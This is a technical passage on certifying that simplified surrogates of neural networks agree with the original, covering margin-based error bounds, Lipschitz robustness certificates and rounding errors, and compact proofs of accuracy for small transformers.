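For a truncated bilinear layer, this takes one more eigenvalue computation per pair of classes. If truncation discards Rᵢ from class i's matrix and Rⱼ from class j's, then eᵢⱼ(x) = xᵀ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)x. By the spectral-tail argument, the smallest valid δᵢⱼ on a ball of radius r is r² times the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of Rᵢ − Rⱼ, or zero if no eigenvalue is negative.

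Suppose a model on the unit ball has two classes with logits xᵀQ_A x and xᵀQ_B x, where Q_A = diag(4, −1, 0.2), as in the earlier example, and Q_B = diag(1, 2, 0.1). Keeping one eigenvector for each class gives the surrogate logits 4x₁² and 2x₂². The error in logit A is −x₂² + 0.2x₃², which ranges from −1 to 0.2 as before. The error in logit B is x₁² + 0.1x₃², which ranges from 0 to 1. The largest absolute error is therefore ε = 1, so the 2ε rule requires a margin above 2.

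For inputs of length 1, the error in the difference A − B is −x₁² − x₂² + 0.1x₃², which lies between −1 and 0.1. The error lowers logit A most at (0, 1, 0) and raises logit B most at (1, 0, 0), and no single input reaches both extremes. A margin above 1 is therefore enough to certify the prediction when the surrogate predicts A, and a margin above 0.1 is enough when it predicts B.

At x = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the surrogate returns scores of 2.56 and 0.72, a margin of 1.84 for A. The network returns 2.20 and 1.36, a margin of 0.84. Both predict A. The pairwise rule certifies this input, but the 2ε rule does not. The pairwise rule's threshold of 1 cannot be lowered, because at x = (1, 1, 0)/√2 the surrogate's margin for A is exactly 1 and the network's scores are tied.

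### Truncating the difference itself

A two-class prediction depends only on the difference between the logits, so one can truncate that difference directly, as Pearce and colleagues did for their true-or-false puzzle. Here Q_A − Q_B = diag(3, −3, 0.1). Keeping two eigenvectors, the same total as in the two separate surrogates, gives 3x₁² − 3x₂². The error is 0.1x₃², which lies between 0 and 0.1. Any positive lead for A therefore certifies the prediction, while B needs a lead above 0.1. The separate truncations dropped −x₂² from A and x₁² from B because they were the smaller terms in each logit, but they matter as much to the difference as the terms the surrogates kept.

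The choice also affects how many inputs each rule can certify. For inputs of length 1 with x₃ = 0, at angles from 0° to 90° from the x₁ axis, the network predicts A up to 45°. The separate surrogates switch to B only at about 54.7°, so they agree with the network on 89% of the angles. The 2ε rule never certifies class B, because the surrogate's lead for B is at most 2.

| Surrogate and rule | Lead needed for A | Lead needed for B | Angles certified |
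|---|---|---|---|
| Separate truncations, 2ε rule | above 2 | above 2 | 39% |
| Separate truncations, pairwise rule | above 1 | above 0.1 | 88% |
| Truncated difference | above 0 | above 0.1 | 99% |

Ten classes have 45 difference matrices, nine of which compare the predicted class with the others. Truncating each matrix separately can produce comparisons that put A above B, B above C and C above A. Certified comparisons cannot form such a cycle, because each matches the network's ranking. A simpler option is to subtract the average of the ten class matrices from each before truncating. This shifts all ten logits by the same amount, so it changes no prediction. It also removes what the classes have in common, so the eigenvectors kept after truncation no longer need to represent it.

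### Using the input's own length

In a bilinear layer without biases, the bound at a particular x can use the factor ‖x‖² instead of r². For example, the input (0.4, 0.3, 0), half the earlier one, has a surrogate margin of 0.46 under separate truncation, which is below the fixed threshold of 1. But its length is 0.5, so a margin above 0.25 is enough, and the pairwise rule certifies it. The true margin is 0.21. The gain is greater on larger domains. On a ball of radius 10, the fixed threshold for class A is 100, while the threshold for (0.8, 0.6, 0) based on its own length is still 1. The margin and this threshold both scale with ‖x‖², so whether an input qualifies depends only on its direction.

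The bound can be tightened further by using the components of x along the kept eigenvectors, which the surrogate already computes, because only the remainder of x can cause an error. At (0.8, 0.6, 0), the kept eigenvector for A accounts for 0.64 of the squared length, so the true logit A can be lower by at most 0.36. The kept eigenvector for B accounts for 0.36, so the true logit B can be higher by at most 0.64. Even the separate bounds now add up to a threshold of 1, which equals the actual error at this input.

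### Agreement, coverage and whole regions

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the surrogate and the network agree, so if the network is wrong about x, the surrogate makes the same wrong prediction. Proving accuracy also requires knowing the correct answers. Gross and colleagues know them for their transformer because its task is to find the largest number in a list.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives figures for a related guarantee, that no small change to an image alters the network's prediction. For a classifier of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the standard calculation certified 46.12% of the test images. Only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong.

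Inputs on the network's decision boundary always stay uncertified. If the network scores i and j equally, the surrogate's lead of i over j cannot exceed δᵢⱼ when the bound is valid. Because logits vary continuously, inputs close to the boundary on at least one side also stay uncertified, unless the error bound is zero. A tighter bound narrows this uncertified strip. Both models may still make the same prediction for many inputs inside it, and running both on a given input shows whether they do.

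One can also express the threshold as a confidence level. With two classes, a margin of m corresponds to a softmax probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so margins of 1 and 2 correspond to 73% and 88%. With more classes, a top probability above the same level still guarantees a large enough margin. Teuber and colleagues similarly proposed a confidence-based form of equivalence for pairs of ReLU networks, which can hold over much larger regions than Top-1 equivalence or ε-equivalence, both of which are coNP-complete to decide. Their tool certified 327% more benchmark queries for confidence-based equivalence than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. Such a guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, but the inputs on which the network is confident might then not be the ones that matter.

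Coverage is the share of inputs that a rule certifies. It is hard to interpret without knowing where the inputs came from and the domain on which the error bound holds. Splitting the uncertified inputs into known failures and open cases also helps. In Murray's CIFAR-10 test, attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4% of the images, which leaves 20.5% neither certified nor refuted. This split is easier for a surrogate, because one can run both models on every uncertified test input and count the disagreements. Although each certificate is a proof, coverage on a test set only estimates coverage on future inputs.

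Certifying separate points does not certify the inputs between them. Certifying a whole region requires a lower bound on the surrogate's margin that holds throughout the region and exceeds the threshold. In the example, the separate surrogates put A ahead by 4x₁² − 2x₂². Moving a distance ρ away from (0.8, 0.6, 0) lowers this lead by at most 6.84ρ + 2ρ². Within a distance of 0.1, the lead stays above 1.13, so the network and surrogate both predict A at every such input in the unit ball. The nearest input where the network's scores tie is about 0.14 away. For a larger surrogate, this step requires a separate proof, though usually an easier one than a proof about the original network.

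### Lipschitz-margin certificates

The comparison of a margin with an error bound comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. This research aims to prove that every input within a distance ρ of x gets the same prediction as x. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, its vector of logits changes by at most Lρ over that distance. The network's output at x can therefore be treated as a constant surrogate for the network on the ball of radius ρ around x, with an error of at most Lρ.

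*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the approach to Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who bounded how much each layer can amplify a change and found the bounds to be very large. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) then proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that no change of length ρ alters a prediction whose margin exceeds √2Lρ. The factor is √2 because two entries of a vector can differ by at most √2 times the vector's length. In the tutorial's general formula, the factor is 2 for changes measured by their largest entry, as in the 2ε rule. In the two-class example, the error vector has length at most 1, so the √2 factor gives a threshold of 1.41, between those of the 2ε rule and the pairwise rule.

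Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a pairwise bound. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of the last weight matrix for classes i and j, the lead of i over j changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) estimates a Lipschitz constant for each logit difference from the whole network, instead of using √2L or adding the constants of the two logits.

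Most of the looseness comes from multiplying the layers' constants. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one found near individual data points. A search can miss steeper slopes, so the factor of 40 may overstate the gap. They addressed the looseness during training by adding √2Lc to every logit except the correct class's, where c is the desired radius, so the network had to achieve a margin large enough for a certificate.

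*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the certificate part of the classifier by adding an "abstain" output to the network. If Kᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of logit i and i is the top class, the extra output is the largest value of fⱼ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ρ over the other classes j. If this is higher than fᵢ(x), the classifier abstains. Two inputs within 2ρ of each other can never receive different classes, because their midpoint lies within ρ of both and would have to belong to both classes. The network always abstains on the decision boundary, and training penalizes it for abstaining on the data. On MNIST, 63% of test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58.

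A single constant that holds over the whole input space can be enough for certification. Leino and colleagues proved that if constants valid only near each point can certify a finite set of points, then some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them with one global constant. The theorem does not show that training will find this classifier. An appendix gives a tighter version of the abstention rule based on logit differences.

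More recent designs keep the product of the layers' constants small by building each layer from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length and so have an operator norm of exactly 1. Most earlier certified systems had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion by updating the matrices while keeping them orthogonal and by replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

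This record is only partly encouraging for surrogates. Tight bounds over large domains are possible, but in these systems they come largely from architecture and training. A researcher who wants to explain an existing network cannot change its weights to make the bounds tighter.

### When the computer rounds

All these proofs treat weights, inputs and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In work first released in March 2026, Murray showed that a certificate proved for real arithmetic can be false for the program that actually runs. Murray targeted a certifier that he, Tobler and Syeda had formally proved correct. The search started from a test image and used a standard attack to find a nearby image that the network classified differently. It then looked along the line between the two images for two points with different predictions, where the certifier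 declared one point safe at a radius that included the other.

Murray found such pairs for all three image classifiers tested, running in the common 32-bit format. Lipschitz bounds overestimate a network's sensitivity, but this slack did not always absorb rounding errors. The radii were far too small to matter in practice at 32 bits, but became meaningful in 16-bit formats. In variants of the three models with adversarially biased weights, a further search refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images at ordinary radii. The failure is therefore more serious for someone who accepts a model from an untrusted source than for someone who trained it.

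Murray's repair treats the network in exact arithmetic as a surrogate for the one that runs. Working through the layers, it bounds how far rounding can push the two apart, counting both the error that each layer inherits and the error that it adds. The certificate then requires

observed lead > Lᵢⱼρ + E₁ + E₂,

where Lᵢⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that difference at x itself, and E₂ bounds it anywhere in the ball of radius ρ. Errors inherited from earlier layers partly cancel in the difference, as in the pairwise rule. The last layer's new rounding errors do not, because the computer rounds the two logits independently, so the bound has to add them.

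The corrected certifier rejected every known counterexample. Its cost in coverage varied widely:

| Classifier and radius | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With extra 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

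The last two classifiers have the same architecture, so size does not explain the difference. The rounding terms grow with the length of the input, while Lᵢⱼρ grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The extra measurements come from running the network once on x in 64-bit arithmetic, and they replace some worst-case estimates with observed values. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray developed the mathematics with help from ChatGPT and Claude Code. The proof assistant Rocq checked the mathematics but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

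A program can also introduce errors when it computes the constants. The power method, a common way to find an operator norm, repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and approaches the norm from below. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code for Leino's networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping early cannot make the constant too small. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm each time, and then takes roots of the final Frobenius norm.

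A sound error bound for a truncated bilinear layer also needs an upper bound on the largest discarded eigenvalue, because an estimate from below could make the error bound too small. If both the network and the surrogate run in floating point, the surrogate's observed lead must exceed δᵢⱼ plus a rounding allowance for each.

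## Low-rank approximations in a transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues used margins to certify a complete transformer, including its attention. They trained 151 small models from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Because the right answers are known, each proof can give a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences. They sought compact proofs, which take far less computation to check than running the model on every sequence.

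Each model was trained on less than 2.5% of the sequences. Running the models on every sequence gave a true mean accuracy of 0.9992, and the proofs give lower bounds on this value.

### Where to attend and what to copy

The models have one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Attention is the step in which a transformer gathers information from other positions in the sequence. At the last position, where the model gives its answer, the head scores all four tokens, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights. Apart from small terms that depend on position, the logit for answer j is

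α₁C[t₁, j] + α₂C[t₂, j] + α₃C[t₃, j] + α₄C[t₄, j] + D[q, j],

where t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers, q is the last of them, and each weight αᵢ is proportional to exp(S[q, tᵢ]/√32). The 32 is the width of the model. S, C and D are 64 × 64 matrices, and each is a product of smaller trained matrices. S is the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. C is the output-value part, which determines how an attended number changes the logits. D is the direct path, through which the last number affects the logits without passing through attention.

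S is very close to rank one. Across the models, its largest singular value averages about 7800 and the next about 13. The singular vector for the last number is almost constant, so the scores hardly depend on q. The entries of the singular vector for the attended number increase steadily with that number. After division by √32, a number's score is on average 1.24 higher than the score of the number just below it, so it gets about 3.4 times the attention weight. For the sequence 10, 40, 38, 7, this puts roughly 92% of the attention on 40 and 8% on 38.

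C copies the attended number, because the largest entry in nearly every row is on the diagonal. Attending to 40, for example, raises the logit for 40 the most. The exceptions are the rows for numbers up to about 6, which matter little because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The entries of D are small, and removing the positional part of the attention scores changed the mean accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The model can therefore be interpreted as attending to the largest number and copying it.

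### Assuming the worst about everything else

Interpretability researchers usually test an account like this by deleting whatever it leaves out, or replacing it with an average, and measuring accuracy again. A proof has to cover every value the omitted parts can take, so Gross and colleagues set each one to whichever possible value worsens the model's performance most, a method they call pessimal ablation. If the right answer still has the highest logit, the model is correct on every input in the group under consideration.

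The most accurate proof, apart from brute force, uses little of the interpretation. It fixes the largest number m, the last number q, and how many of the other numbers are smaller than m. Attention contributes a weighted average to a wrong answer's lead over m. This average is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of the weighted effects and whose denominator is the sum of the weights. If two of the smaller numbers, x and y, differ, changing both to x gives one fraction and changing both to y gives another. The original numerator and denominator are averages of those in the two new fractions, in the same proportions, so the original fraction lies between them. At least one of the changes therefore does not reduce the wrong answer's lead.

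Repeating this step produces a sequence with at most three distinct numbers: m, q and one other. Checking these "pure" sequences with the worst order and worst positional effects is enough to certify the mixed ones. Suppose m is 50, q is 20, and two of the remaining three numbers are smaller than 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. If the check succeeds for 45 of the 50 possible smaller numbers, the proof certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences. It counts the other 1,425 as wrong, although the model may answer many of them correctly.

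The cubic proof, in which the number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, certified a mean accuracy of 0.953 in about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. Brute force needs about 2⁴⁷, four million times as many. The advantage increases with longer lists. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an accuracy of 0.884, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 0.995.

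A proof that runs in subcubic time cannot enumerate combinations of m, q and a third number. It has to rely on the interpretation of the model, which shows that attention falls off quickly as numbers get smaller. The proof can therefore ignore which smaller numbers appear, provided that each is at least some gap below m, and assume the most harmful effect on the logits that any such number could have.

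In the most closely studied model, attending to the largest number, m, usually puts the correct logit at least 7 above any other. A smaller number's effects on the logits of two answers can differ by about 43. A number just below m receives about a third of m's attention weight, so its worst effect is about 13, enough to overturn the lead of 7. For a number three below m, the worst effect is only about 1.1. The bound therefore relies on a gap between m and the smaller numbers, typically of one to five, which leaves about 6.9% of sequences in this model without a guarantee. The simplest way to find the right gaps takes longer than brute force, but the operation counts include only checking the gaps, not finding them.

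A looser bound on the attention scores requires a wider gap between the largest number and the others, which excludes more sequences. The other three numbers are all at least 3 below the largest in 85% of sequences, but at least 10 below it in only 53%.

### Keeping a shared variable together

Handling the parts of the model separately can also make a bound loose because different parts depend on the same variable. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to vary two variables at a time. For example:

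| | f(x, y), for the two values of x | g(y, z), for the two values of z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 or 11 | −10 or −9 |
| y = 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The true minimum is 0. Adding the separate minima gives 0 + (−10) = −10, which is lower because it uses y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g.

The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of f over x, which depends only on y, into the second term. The averages are 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. Adding them to g gives a minimum of 0.5, and f falls below its average by at most 0.5. The new bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is exact.

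The trick works well when f varies mostly with y. Its bound is always sound, but can be worse than the one from minimizing f and g separately. For example, if f is 0 or 10 for y = 1 and always 0 for y = 2, and g is zero throughout, the separate minima give the exact answer, 0, while the trick gives −5.

The transformer's direct path favours some answers over others in nearly the same way whatever the last number is. The attention that the largest number receives also varies little with the last number. Averaging over the last number therefore loses little, and it raised the sub-cubic proof's certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

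### Bounding only the differences within a row

The 0.702 proof still requires multiplying out all of S. A proof that needs less computation keeps the leading low-rank part of S and uses the factors of the remainder R to bound it. Each row of R contains the errors in the attention scores for one value of the last number. Adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which softmax cancels, so only the differences within a row of R can change the attention. The same holds for the direct path, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the prediction.

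Gross and colleagues bound these differences without multiplying the matrices. Let a be a row of A, and let the range of a row be its largest entry minus its smallest. Then

range of the row aB ≤ |a₁| × range of row 1 of B + |a₂| × range of row 2 of B + …

For any row a of A, two entries of aB differ by at most the sum over k of |aₖ| times the range of row k of B (its largest entry minus its smallest). This is because the difference between entries i and j of aB is the sum of aₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ) over all k, and no difference inside the brackets is larger than the range of row k. This "max row-diff" bound needs one range for each row of B and one weighted sum for each row of A. If A has n rows, and B has m rows and p columns, the number of operations grows as nm + mp, instead of the nmp needed to multiply A by B.

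Take a = (1, 1) and let B have rows (5, 6, 5) and (10, 10, 11). Both rows have a range of 1, so the bound on the range of aB is 2. The actual product, (15, 16, 16), has a range of 1. A bound from singular values is much looser here. The largest singular value of B is 20.2 and the length of a is 1.41, so the product has length at most 28.5. Multiplying by √2, as in the Lipschitz-margin rule, gives a bound of 40 on the difference between two entries. Most of that comes from the large constant part of each row, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

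### Certified accuracy and its cost

The table gives averages over the 151 models. The third column shows the result when the proofs bound the approximation error using only singular values.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | With singular-value bounds only | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank query-key part | 0.675 | 0.284 | 2²² |
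| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2²¹ |
| Both low-rank | 0.610 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2²¹ |

A model that always answers 63, the most common maximum, would be right 6.1% of the time, so even an accuracy bound of 0.284 rules out that strategy. A bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ rules out almost nothing, since it certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat one number four times, because the algorithm handles them without an error bound.

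The difference between 0.284 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ probably reflects where the errors enter. An error in the attention scores widens the required gap, so certified accuracy falls gradually. An error in the direct path enters the logits directly. Once the allowance for that error exceeds the right answer's lead, the proof cannot use the margin rule to certify any of the sequences that depend on that lead.

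At this size, the low-rank approximations save no computation. They remove some matrix products, but the proof still multiplies out C because the researchers found no efficient way to bound it. The approximations are useful here for testing whether the rank-one description of attention supports a guarantee. The drop from 0.702 to 0.675 suggests that it mostly does.

Because each proof certifies groups of sequences, reweighting the groups gives an accuracy bound for any other distribution of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. That bound may be poor if the distribution favours groups for which the proof gives weak bounds. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding to future work.

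### Why bounds on the factors multiply

The remainder R is a product of four matrices, which come from the embedding of the last number, the query weights, the key weights and the embedding of the attended number. Before bounding R, the researchers removed the two leading singular components from each embedding factor and the leading one from each weight matrix. They kept every product involving these components separate from R, so R is the product of what is left of the four factors.

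In the model they studied most closely, multiplying out R shows that two entries in the same row differ by at most 1.85. On this scale, before the division by √32, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. The real error is therefore about a quarter of the difference between one number and the next, which is harmless. The bounds on it vary enormously:

| Method | Bound on differences within a row | Multiple of the true value |
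|---|---|---|
| Row differences, after multiplying some factors | 7.9 | 4 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 6 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 9 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 43 | 23 |
| Row differences, without multiplying any factors | 97 | 52 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,732 | about 1,500 |

All six bounds are sound, but only those based on the product of the matrices, rather than on each matrix separately, are within a factor of ten of the true value.

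The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, but it can be much smaller. For the operator norm, the two are equal only if each matrix's largest output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have operator norm 1, yet their product is zero. A bound based only on the two norms can't be lower than 1, because other pairs of matrices with the same norms have a product of norm 1.

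The four factors of R look like noise, which rarely aligns in this way. If they were independent random matrices, the Frobenius norm of their product would be smaller than the product of their norms by a factor of about √32, or 5.7, for each of the three multiplications through 32 dimensions, and by a factor of about 181 in total. The product of the four norms is 1,932, so the expected norm of R is about 10.7, close to the measured value of about 12. Almost all the excess in the last row of the table therefore comes from assuming an alignment that the trained matrices don't have.

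Approximating S itself avoids this problem. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-one approximation of S has an operator-norm error of only about 13, while S itself has a norm of 7800. This error already includes the effect of any cancellation between the factors. However, approximating S directly requires either the full product or a decomposition that takes all four factors into account.

A bound of 97 equals about 14 steps between neighbouring numbers, and proofs that bound the query-key remainder in this way certify a mean accuracy of only 0.316. A bound of 2,732 equals about 390 steps. Only 63 steps separate the smallest number from the largest, so this bound would not rule out the noise reversing every attention preference in the model.

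A short explanation of why the errors do not line up would solve the problem, but the researchers have none. They speculate that no short explanation exists for many networks, and they suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. One of their measurements gives a reason for caution about such estimates. When they refilled the four factors with random values from the same distributions, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The trained model's value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so treating the remainder as pure noise would have underestimated the true error by almost a third.

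### Closeness to rank one and the quality of the proof

A rank-one surrogate should support better guarantees in models whose S is closer to rank one. The 151 models vary enough to test this, since the ratio of the first singular value to the second averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. Proofs that bound the remainder by its largest singular value certified about two percentage points more of a model's true accuracy for every increase of 100 in this ratio. The fitted line explained 41% of the variation between models, and 22% to 42% among models trained on longer lists or a larger vocabulary. This supports the expected link, but most of the variation has other causes.

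Across different kinds of proof, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the interpretation give weaker bounds because they compress the model further and lose more information. Gross and colleagues measure the compression by counting the values that a proof must still check individually. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰ of these, one for each logit on each sequence, and the low-rank query-key proof leaves about 2¹². A fair comparison of two interpretations therefore has to use proofs that need the same amount of computation.

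The researchers propose using proofs to grade interpretations, subject to that condition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts the idea in a framework for judging explanations of how networks work, where a tight bound indicates that an explanation is accurate and a proof that takes little compute indicates that it is simple.

The certified accuracy also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For the same models and the same rank-one structure, the low-rank query-key proof certifies an accuracy of 0.284 or 0.675, depending on how it bounds the remainder. So a low certified accuracy may only mean that nobody has found a tight enough bound, though a high one is good evidence for the interpretation behind the proof.

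### Modular addition and group operations

The max-of-four models have no MLP, although MLPs contain most of the nonlinear computation in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a ReLU MLP with 512 neurons. Their one-layer transformer adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, so the MLP performs all the nonlinear computation.

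Zhong and colleagues had described the algorithm a year earlier. The model places the two numbers a and b on a circle, at angles ka and kb for some frequency k, and averages the two points. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a + b), and the last layer compares the result with kc for every possible answer c. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running every input through the MLP.

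Yip and colleagues explain the doubling as numerical integration. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle φ. Its effect on the logit for c is roughly proportional to ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ). Summing over the neurons approximates the area under this curve as φ goes round the circle, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. The exact area is ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The surrogate replaces the sum over neurons with this formula. The formula applies because the angle in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. For one frequency, a straight line explains over 99% of the variation. The interpretation also held in another 150 transformers.

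Bounding the surrogate's error starts with splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear and easy to handle exactly. For the second, the curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the height of its rectangle is wrong by at most 2d. Adding this error over all rectangles gives a bound that depends only on the neurons' angles and the rectangles' widths, which come from the weights.

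For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons around the circle. With even spacing and equal widths, a rough calculation gives an error bound of about 0.17. The integral of the absolute-value part has an average magnitude of 0.85, so the relative error would be about 20%. The real gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, so the bound for the trained model has to be looser.

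Yip and colleagues report that they can compute non-vacuous bounds in time linear in the number of parameters. They define non-vacuous as a relative error below 1, which is a weak standard. A surrogate that always returned zero would have a relative error of about 1, and an error just below that could easily exceed the margin between the right answer and its closest rival. The speed also matters little here, because there are only 59² = 3,481 inputs. The result is more important as an example of an explanation that limits the sum of many small errors. All the neurons sample the same smooth curve, so their total error shrinks as the gaps between the samples narrow. The noise in the max-of-four model has no comparable structure.

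Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations. A group operation is a rule that combines two elements into a third, such as modular addition or carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the proofs for both tasks gave non-vacuous bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds.

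According to the same paper, the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that people have so far written the proofs by hand. The paper proposes deriving them from a sparse crosscoder instead. A crosscoder resembles the sparse autoencoders used on bilinear language models, but its features are shared across layers, so a proof could follow one set of features through the network without relating a separate set at each layer.

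## Rounded weights in a three-layer digit classifier and the growth of error with depth

The transformers in the previous section had one layer each. In a deeper network, an error in one layer passes through every later layer, and each can enlarge it. Rounding the weights is a convenient way to study this growth because it changes every layer slightly without changing the architecture. The same analysis covers any other change to the weights, such as pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or replacing a matrix with one of lower rank.

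### Old error and new error

Suppose layer i of the original network computes hᵢ = φ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where h₀ is the input, and the surrogate computes h̃ᵢ in the same way with weights W̃ᵢ. The activation function φ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never increases the distance between two numbers. ReLU has this property. The error after layer i is therefore at most the length of W̃ᵢh̃ᵢ₋₁ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁. Adding and subtracting W̃ᵢhᵢ₋₁ splits this difference into two parts:

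W̃ᵢ(h̃ᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁) + (W̃ᵢ − Wᵢ)hᵢ₋₁.

The left part is the error from earlier layers after it has passed through the new weights. The right part is the error that layer i adds itself. If Δᵢ is the worst-case error after layer i and Bᵢ₋₁ is the greatest length of hᵢ₋₁ over the input domain, then

Δᵢ ≤ ‖W̃ᵢ‖Δᵢ₋₁ + ‖W̃ᵢ − Wᵢ‖Bᵢ₋₁.

Both networks receive the same input, so Δ₀ = 0. Rounding the biases as well adds ‖b̃ᵢ − bᵢ‖ to the right-hand side. For a low-rank surrogate, ‖W̃ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ is the largest discarded singular value.

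Let εᵢ stand for the layer's own error, ‖W̃ᵢ − Wᵢ‖Bᵢ₋₁. Applying the inequality n times gives a bound for a network of n layers:

Δₙ ≤ εₙ + ‖W̃ₙ‖εₙ₋₁ + ‖W̃ₙ‖‖W̃ₙ₋₁‖εₙ₋₂ + … + ‖W̃ₙ‖‖W̃ₙ₋₁‖…‖W̃₂‖ε₁.

The error each layer introduces is multiplied by the norms of all later layers. Suppose ten layers each introduce an error of 0.001. If every norm is 1, the bound is 0.01. If every norm is 2, the bound is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1.023, and the first layer accounts for about half of it. If every norm is ½, the bound stays below 0.002 however many layers there are. Rapid growth in the bound therefore comes from large norms, not from depth alone.

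Some networks attain this bound. In a chain of ten ReLU neurons that each double their input, raising every bias by 0.001 raises the output by exactly 1.023 for any positive input. A proof that uses only the norms and each layer's own error therefore can't give a smaller bound.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, unrolled the same recursion for ReLU networks without biases. They proved that if the change in each layer's weights has a norm of at most 1/n of that layer's norm, the output changes by at most

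e × B × (‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖Wₙ‖) × (‖W̃₁ − W₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W̃ₙ − Wₙ‖/‖Wₙ‖),

where B is the length of the longest input and e is about 2.718. In this form, the same relative change counts equally in every layer. An early error passes through more layers, but a late layer multiplies its weight changes by activations that the earlier layers may already have enlarged.

The proof is meant to limit how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. It adds random noise to the weights and uses the bound to find how much noise the network tolerates before any output shifts by a quarter of a chosen margin. The more noise a network tolerates, the better the guarantee for new data.

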